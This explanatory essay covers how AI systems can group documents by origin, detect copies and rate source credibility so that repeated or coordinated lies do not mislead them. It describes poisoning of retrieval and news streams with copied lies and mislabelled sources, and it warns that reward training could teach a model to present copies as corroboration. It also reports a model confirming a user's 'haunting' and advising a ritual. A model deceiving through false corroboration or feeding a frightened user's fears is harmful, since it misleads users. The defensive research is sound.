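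Fiction and hypotheticals require a model to reason from premises known to be false. A novelist may want to know how trees would grow on a planet with weak gravity, and a historian may want an explanation of combustion that an eighteenth-century chemist would accept. A model that did not reason from such premises would be useless for this work.

Models can play a role without much change in what they represent as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, such as Darwin in 1882. When only prompted, the model played its part convincingly, but probes of its internal activity, like those in the SDF experiments, showed little change in which statements it represented as true. Training can weaken this separation between the role and the model's own representations. When the researchers trained the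 model more deeply to be a character, it defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% after simpler training on examples.

However, the user sees only the words. Nicholls and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast tended to treat ambiguous messages as invitations to write fiction together. When a user opened a conversation by claiming that their reflection was a malevolent being, the model confirmed the haunting and told them to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backward. That might suit a horror story, but a frightened person could take it as advice. If a model can't tell whether a user is writing fiction, it should ask.

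Once the premise is clear, the model has to keep two probabilities apart. Working out what a theory predicts gives the probability of an observation if the theory is true. It doesn't make the theory any more probable until someone checks the prediction. Suppose the user asks what weaker gravity at night would do to a pendulum clock. The model could reply:

> "If gravity were 0.2% weaker all night, a pendulum clock would run about 0.1% slow and lose roughly 43 seconds between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. I got that figure by assuming your theory, so it isn't evidence for the theory, and neither are the equation and the summary I wrote earlier. Our only evidence so far is two readings from one kitchen scale, which may drift as the room cools. You could test the theory by comparing a pendulum clock with your phone at dusk and again at dawn."

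A novelist asking about an invented planet would need only the first sentence of the reply. The user with the kitchen scale also needs the rest, which helps keep them from treating the model's arithmetic as a 51st statement. If the clock keeps good time all night, the theory is almost certainly false. If it loses 43 seconds night after night, the user will have some evidence that didn't come from the scale or the conversation, and a good reason to check whether the cold affects the clock too.

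## Making a system weigh origins instead of documents

The conversation about gravity ended with 50 statements in favor of the theory, all of them going back to two readings from one kitchen scale. A program that records where each statement came from could supply the model with that fact before it answers. The same approach works for search results, news feeds and uploaded files. It has five steps:

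1. Group the documents by origin.
2. Show the model one document from each group.
3. Attach information about each origin from records outside the documents.
4. Look for a check outside the set.
5. State the conclusion together with its condition, such as "if these records are genuine".

Even correct answers often have fewer original sources than citations. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed a correctness check. In 33.2% of them, several cited web addresses led back to the same original evidence.

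### Grouping documents by origin

Metales and colleagues measured how common copying is in a random sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Their program splits the opening of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and links two articles from different outlets if at least 60% of their combined sequences appear in both.

The share of articles linked to a near-copy at another outlet, 18.9%, is probably too low, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so would have been missing many articles' copies. Most of the 12,243 groups contained two outlets, but 165 contained more than ten.

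To find out why the articles matched, the researchers labeled 150 of the linked pairs.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both carried the same news agency story | 52 |
| One company owned both outlets | 40 |
| One outlet licensed the text from another | 22 |
| Both reproduced the same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished another's article | 1 |
| Error, such as matching login pages | 27 |

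Removing lines that appeared in at least 20 articles eliminated most of the errors and raised the share of correct links from 82% to 97%. Common ownership was almost as often the cause as agency stories, so a register of newspaper owners would help a system judge whether two outlets are separate.

Shared mistakes are another sign of copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that sources that share false values are much more likely to be connected than sources that share true ones. Suppose two databases each give the right date for a bridge inspection 90% of the time, and otherwise pick one of ten wrong dates at random. If the databases are independent, both give the right date with probability 0.81 and the same wrong date with probability 0.001. If one copies the other, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. A shared right date multiplies the odds of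 copying by only about 1.1, while a shared wrong date multiplies them by 100.

But a system has to know which date is wrong before it can use this. It can estimate what is true, how accurate each source is and which sources copied, all together, revising each estimate in light of the others. In a case study in *Data Fusion* (2015), this approach made the conclusions significantly more accurate. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that real copying can be more complicated, since several sources may copy from the same one or copy something that was already a copy.

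### Showing one document from each group

Metales and colleagues tested the second step in a simulated news stream. A small model kept learning new claims, and a larger model decided which ones the small model should accept. Each simulation contained 500 true claims and 171 lies. Every lie had one origin and ten verbatim copies. The larger model received either all the reports so far, up to ten, or only the earliest from each group that the program had detected.

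| Judge | Lies accepted, all reports | Lies accepted, one per group | Truths accepted, all reports | Truths accepted, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| phi4 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Removing copies reduced the share of lies that judges accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the judge. The share of truths they accepted fell by an average of at most 4.2 points. Gemini Flash improved least because it already accepted most claims after a single report.

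Skipping the judge and accepting any claim with enough reports worked badly. A rule requiring three reports accepted every copied lie and only a quarter of the truths. Requiring two groups still let in 57% of the copied lies. The program recognizes a lightly edited reprint 92% of the time, so the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92^10, or 0.57. Any copy it misses looks like a second origin, so sending more copies helps an attacker.

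Deleting copies can also delete useful information. *Whose Facts Win?* warns against removing repeated text without regard to its source. Suppose an anonymous blog and a road agency publish the same text about a bridge. If the system keeps only the blog's version because it came first, the model won't get the information that the agency also published it. The system should therefore show the text once, list everyone who published it, and note any publishers known to check what they print.

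### Reworded copies and coordinated sources

Comparing five-word sequences does not detect reworded copies. Metales and colleagues had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite 200 articles, and this method linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals.

They then tried comparing named entities, such as people, places, organizations, dates and amounts. A rewrite usually keeps these, while a reporter who covers the same event separately tends to find another witness or a new figure. The later report's novelty is the share of its entities and quotations that are missing from the earlier one. If it contains ten and eight are in the earlier report, its novelty is 0.2. The test treats a later report with a novelty below 0.4 as a copy.

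This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini's and 81% of Llama's, and it wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. A randomly chosen rewrite had lower novelty than a randomly chosen independent report about 98% or 99% of the time. When phi4 also added invented names and figures, the test still caught 74% of its rewrites.

The test did much worse on articles that human journalists had based on the same source, detecting only 17% of 63 pairs. A journalist who rewrites an agency story or press release often adds new names and figures. Some of these may come from fresh reporting, but the article's central claim can still depend entirely on that source.

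The test can also hide disagreement. A report that a bridge failed inspection and a report that it passed may contain the same names and dates, so the program could group them and show the model only the earlier one. A system should compare the reports' claims before it sets one aside.

For a more realistic trial, Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on them. The table shows the share of lies the judges accepted.

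| How the lie spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Reworded copies | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Reworded copies with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Two sources that coordinated | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The results for reprints are too favorable, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those groups of articles. The results for reworded copies don't have this problem. But the judges read only the inserted sentence and the outlet's name, so the trial doesn't show how they would handle whole articles.

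The last row shows an unsolved problem. If two people agree on a lie and then write separately, there is no copied text to detect. Ownership records and publication times might reveal a connection, but the articles may contain no sign of one.

### Retraining a model to discount repetition

A developer can also try to change how the model responds to copies. In *Whose Facts Win?*, instructions to ignore repetition usually had too little effect, so the researchers retrained Gemma 3 4B using a frozen version of itself as the teacher. The teacher answered a question after reading two conflicting tables. The model being trained read the same tables with one repeated, and was rewarded for giving the teacher's answer.

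The researchers trained the model on newspapers and private individuals and tested it on government agencies and social media users. They also gave it a prompt about source credibility. Before retraining, repeating an unattributed table shifted the model's preference against a government agency by 45.9 percentage points. After retraining, the shift fell by 79.2%, to 9.55 points. When nothing was repeated, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency.

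This is a large improvement, but it comes from one small model choosing between two fixed answers. The training examples contained only repetition, with no second source that had gathered its own information. The model therefore learned to give repeated text less weight, which is useful, but it had no chance to learn when agreement should carry more weight.

Zhao and colleagues trained small models to score answers using up to six checks, including whether the cited support has at least two independent origins and whether the answer deals properly with conflicting sources. When they used these scores to train a model that writes answers, the average score from a separate AI judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a scale of 1 to 7. The scores measure how well an answer uses its documents, so a high score doesn't mean the answer is true.

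Training on such a score could also teach a model to make copies look independent. Zhao and colleagues point out that if all the support in a set comes from one origin, no honest answer can score above 3. A higher score means the grader made a mistake or the model has learned to present copies as corroboration.

### Where credibility scores come from

Once a system has identified the origins, it has to rate how reliable each one is. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows an idea from Islamic scholars, who judged reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words partly by the chain of people who had passed them on. Its system records a similar chain for every claim. A second chain can raise a claim's grade only if the two chains share no narrator, AI model family or earlier source. The system correctly withheld the higher grade in eight control cases, but the paper describes that experiment as more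 a test of the mechanism than of whether the chains were really independent.

Some methods use credibility labels that someone else has supplied. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each type of source a fixed weight, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for AI-generated text, and multiplied it by a score for how closely each document matched the question. In a test with 120 health documents and ten questions, the share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

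The method did much less to keep out deliberately misleading documents. Their share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two of the ten questions. These documents also carried accurate labels, such as "AI-generated". If an attacker labeled the same text as peer-reviewed research, the method would give it the highest weight.

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks documents into single facts and scores the credibility of each, so that one false sentence doesn't discredit a whole page. The researchers tested the system on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. With Llama 3 8B, adding one false document per question cut an ordinary RAG system's share of exactly correct answers from 49.9% to 19.3%. ReliableRAG got 55.1% right when the researchers gave every Wikipedia document a credibility score of 10 and every false one a score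 of 1. When a language model estimated the scores, the best result was 40.3%.

The method is clearly useful even with estimated scores, but the gap of almost 15 points shows how much perfect labels can exaggerate a defense's effectiveness. The scoring model checks whether the people and things in a statement exist and whether the stated relation between them is correct. This works best for facts the model learned in training and would probably help little with a bridge inspection from last week.

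### Using agreement as a signal

Other methods need no credibility labels because they estimate credibility from agreement. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, assume that credible documents resemble each other in meaning. Their method represents each document as a point, arranged so that similar documents lie close together. It then estimates how far each document is from an unseen true one, using the squared distances d between three documents i, j and k:

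distance of i from the truth = ½ × (d_ij + d_ik − d_jk)

The method treats a document as more credible when this distance is shorter. It improved accuracy on most of the question-answering tests, but Adila and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if more than half the documents are unreliable.

The formula also fails when one document copies another. If j is an exact copy of i, then d_ij is zero and d_ik equals d_jk, so the formula puts both at zero distance from the truth. It assumes that documents err independently, but a copy repeats the original's errors.

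*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses a more discriminating measure of agreement. To score a source, the system takes a set of claims from the other documents and records whether the source supports or contradicts each one. It counts how often two sources agree about the same claim and subtracts how often their verdicts match on different claims. Only sources that score well contribute to the final summary.

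Suppose half the claims are true and two websites each judge 80% of them correctly. Their verdicts on the same claim match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and their verdicts on different claims match with probability 0.5. Each website's score is the difference, 0.18. A website that endorses every claim would match either of them half the time in both cases, so it would score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Jiang, Feng and Mehta prove that a source gets its best expected score by gathering information and reporting it honestly. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the other sources are informative on average and that the sources are conditionally independent. If one website copies the other's verdicts, the two always agree about the same claim and each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, far more than the honest pair. A system should therefore group documents by origin before it calculates these scores.

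Consistency can also help predict whether a model will stick to a correct answer, but in one study, repeating the same answer showed very little about this. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8%.

Xu and colleagues then asked about related facts. If the original question was who held a post in a mathematical organization, for example, they might ask about that person's career. They scored each fact by multiplying the share of correct answers to the original question by an average of the shares for about eight related ones. When other AI agents gave misleading answers in a test, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the facts with the highest scores and 28.8% for those with the lowest. Three other models showed a similar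 difference.

This use of consistency is legitimate because the researchers compared the answers with verified facts. Without that comparison, a model could score highly for consistent false answers, such as those that synthetic document finetuning produces. The score also measures resistance to pressure, which is valuable only when the answer is right. Xu and colleagues trained a model to keep new facts stable across different contexts, and warn that the same training could make it keep repeating errors after someone corrects it.

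A system can use agreement between separate measurements, or with facts that someone else has established, as evidence, but agreement among ten documents of unknown authorship may not be evidence at all.

### Checking outside the set and stating the condition

Grouping documents by origin makes outside checks easier. If ten documents have three origins, someone can call three inspectors instead of tracking down ten authors. To be useful, a check must also be one that a forged file would probably fail, such as looking up the inspections in the public register.

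Checks still take time, so a system should save them for questions that could change a decision. Suppose closing a sound bridge for a day wastes $20,000, and leaving a failed one open carries an expected loss of $100,000. Closing the bridge is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above one in six. Two reports from separate inspectors give a credence of 0.32, which justifies closing it, but a report and its copy give only 0.136. The decision therefore depends on whether there was a second inspection, so it is well worth a phone call to find out.

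If nobody can make the check in time, the model should say what its conclusion depends on. For three reports with a 1% prior risk of fabrication, the chance of a single author after reading them was 0.35. If the reports are genuine, the credence is 0.587. If one person made them all up, it stays at 0.05. The overall credence is the weighted average:

0.65 × 0.587 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.40

The model could write:

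> "If these are genuine reports from three inspectors who worked separately, there is about a 59% chance that the bridge failed. I can't confirm from the file that they are. Allowing for the risk that one person wrote all three, I'd put the chance at about 40%. The public register should show whether the three inspections took place."

The second figure is necessary because a conditional statement alone can mislead. "If these records are genuine, the bridge failed" is equally true whether the file is honest or a good forgery. The 40% depends partly on a guess about how common fabrication is, so the model should be ready to explain that guess.

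The evidence for this last step is mostly indirect. Some models, including phi4 and Gemini Pro, withheld judgment when they could answer "Unsure". But that doesn't show that they can estimate the probability of forgery or that users will remember the condition.

### The cost of demanding a second source

Many true claims have only one source. For example, only one inspector may have looked under a bridge. A system loses evidence if it ignores that inspector's report until someone else confirms it.

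Metales and colleagues varied how many true claims in their simulation had a single source. The rule requiring two groups accepted 80% of the true claims when a fifth of them had one source, but only 22% when four fifths did. It still accepted more than 40% of the copied lies. Showing phi4 one report per group reduced the share of true claims it accepted by only 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points over the same range, because phi4 could still accept a claim with one report.

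How many true claims are lost by removing copies also depends on the model judging them. In the trial with real articles, removing copies reduced phi4's acceptance of true claims by 2.4 points and Llama 3.2's by about 10. Llama had been accepting many true claims just because they appeared several times. When the lies came from coordinated sources, removing copies made Llama's results worse. It accepted as many lies as before but fewer truths, so the share of lies among the claims it accepted rose from 23% to 30%.

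Credibility weights can be too strict in a different way. *Whose Facts Win?* points out that lobbyists can influence institutions, and that people whom institutions ignore may sometimes be more credible than the official account. A low weight for private individuals would make their reports hard to find even when they were the only witnesses.

A system can avoid much of this harm if it can wait instead of having to accept or reject a report immediately. It could keep a single report, mark it as unconfirmed and look for a second origin. Meanwhile, people can take simple precautions, such as sending another inspector to the bridge.

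### A checklist for judging a system

Like the copying experiments, these tests should use invented subjects.

1. Give the system one report, then ten reprints of it. Its confidence should hardly change.
2. Reword the reprints and add invented details. Its confidence should still hardly change if outside records trace them all to one report.
3. Add a second report whose separate origin an outside record confirms. Its confidence should rise.
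4. Give it a single report from a fairly good source. It should treat the claim as more likely than before, without treating it as established.
5. Change a document's label from "blog" to "government agency" without any outside record to support the change. Its confidence should hardly move.
6. Include a report that has the same names and dates as the others but contradicts them. The answer should mention the disagreement.
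7. Ask what the answer depends on. The system should name the condition, estimate how likely it is to hold, and suggest an outside check that could show it to be false.
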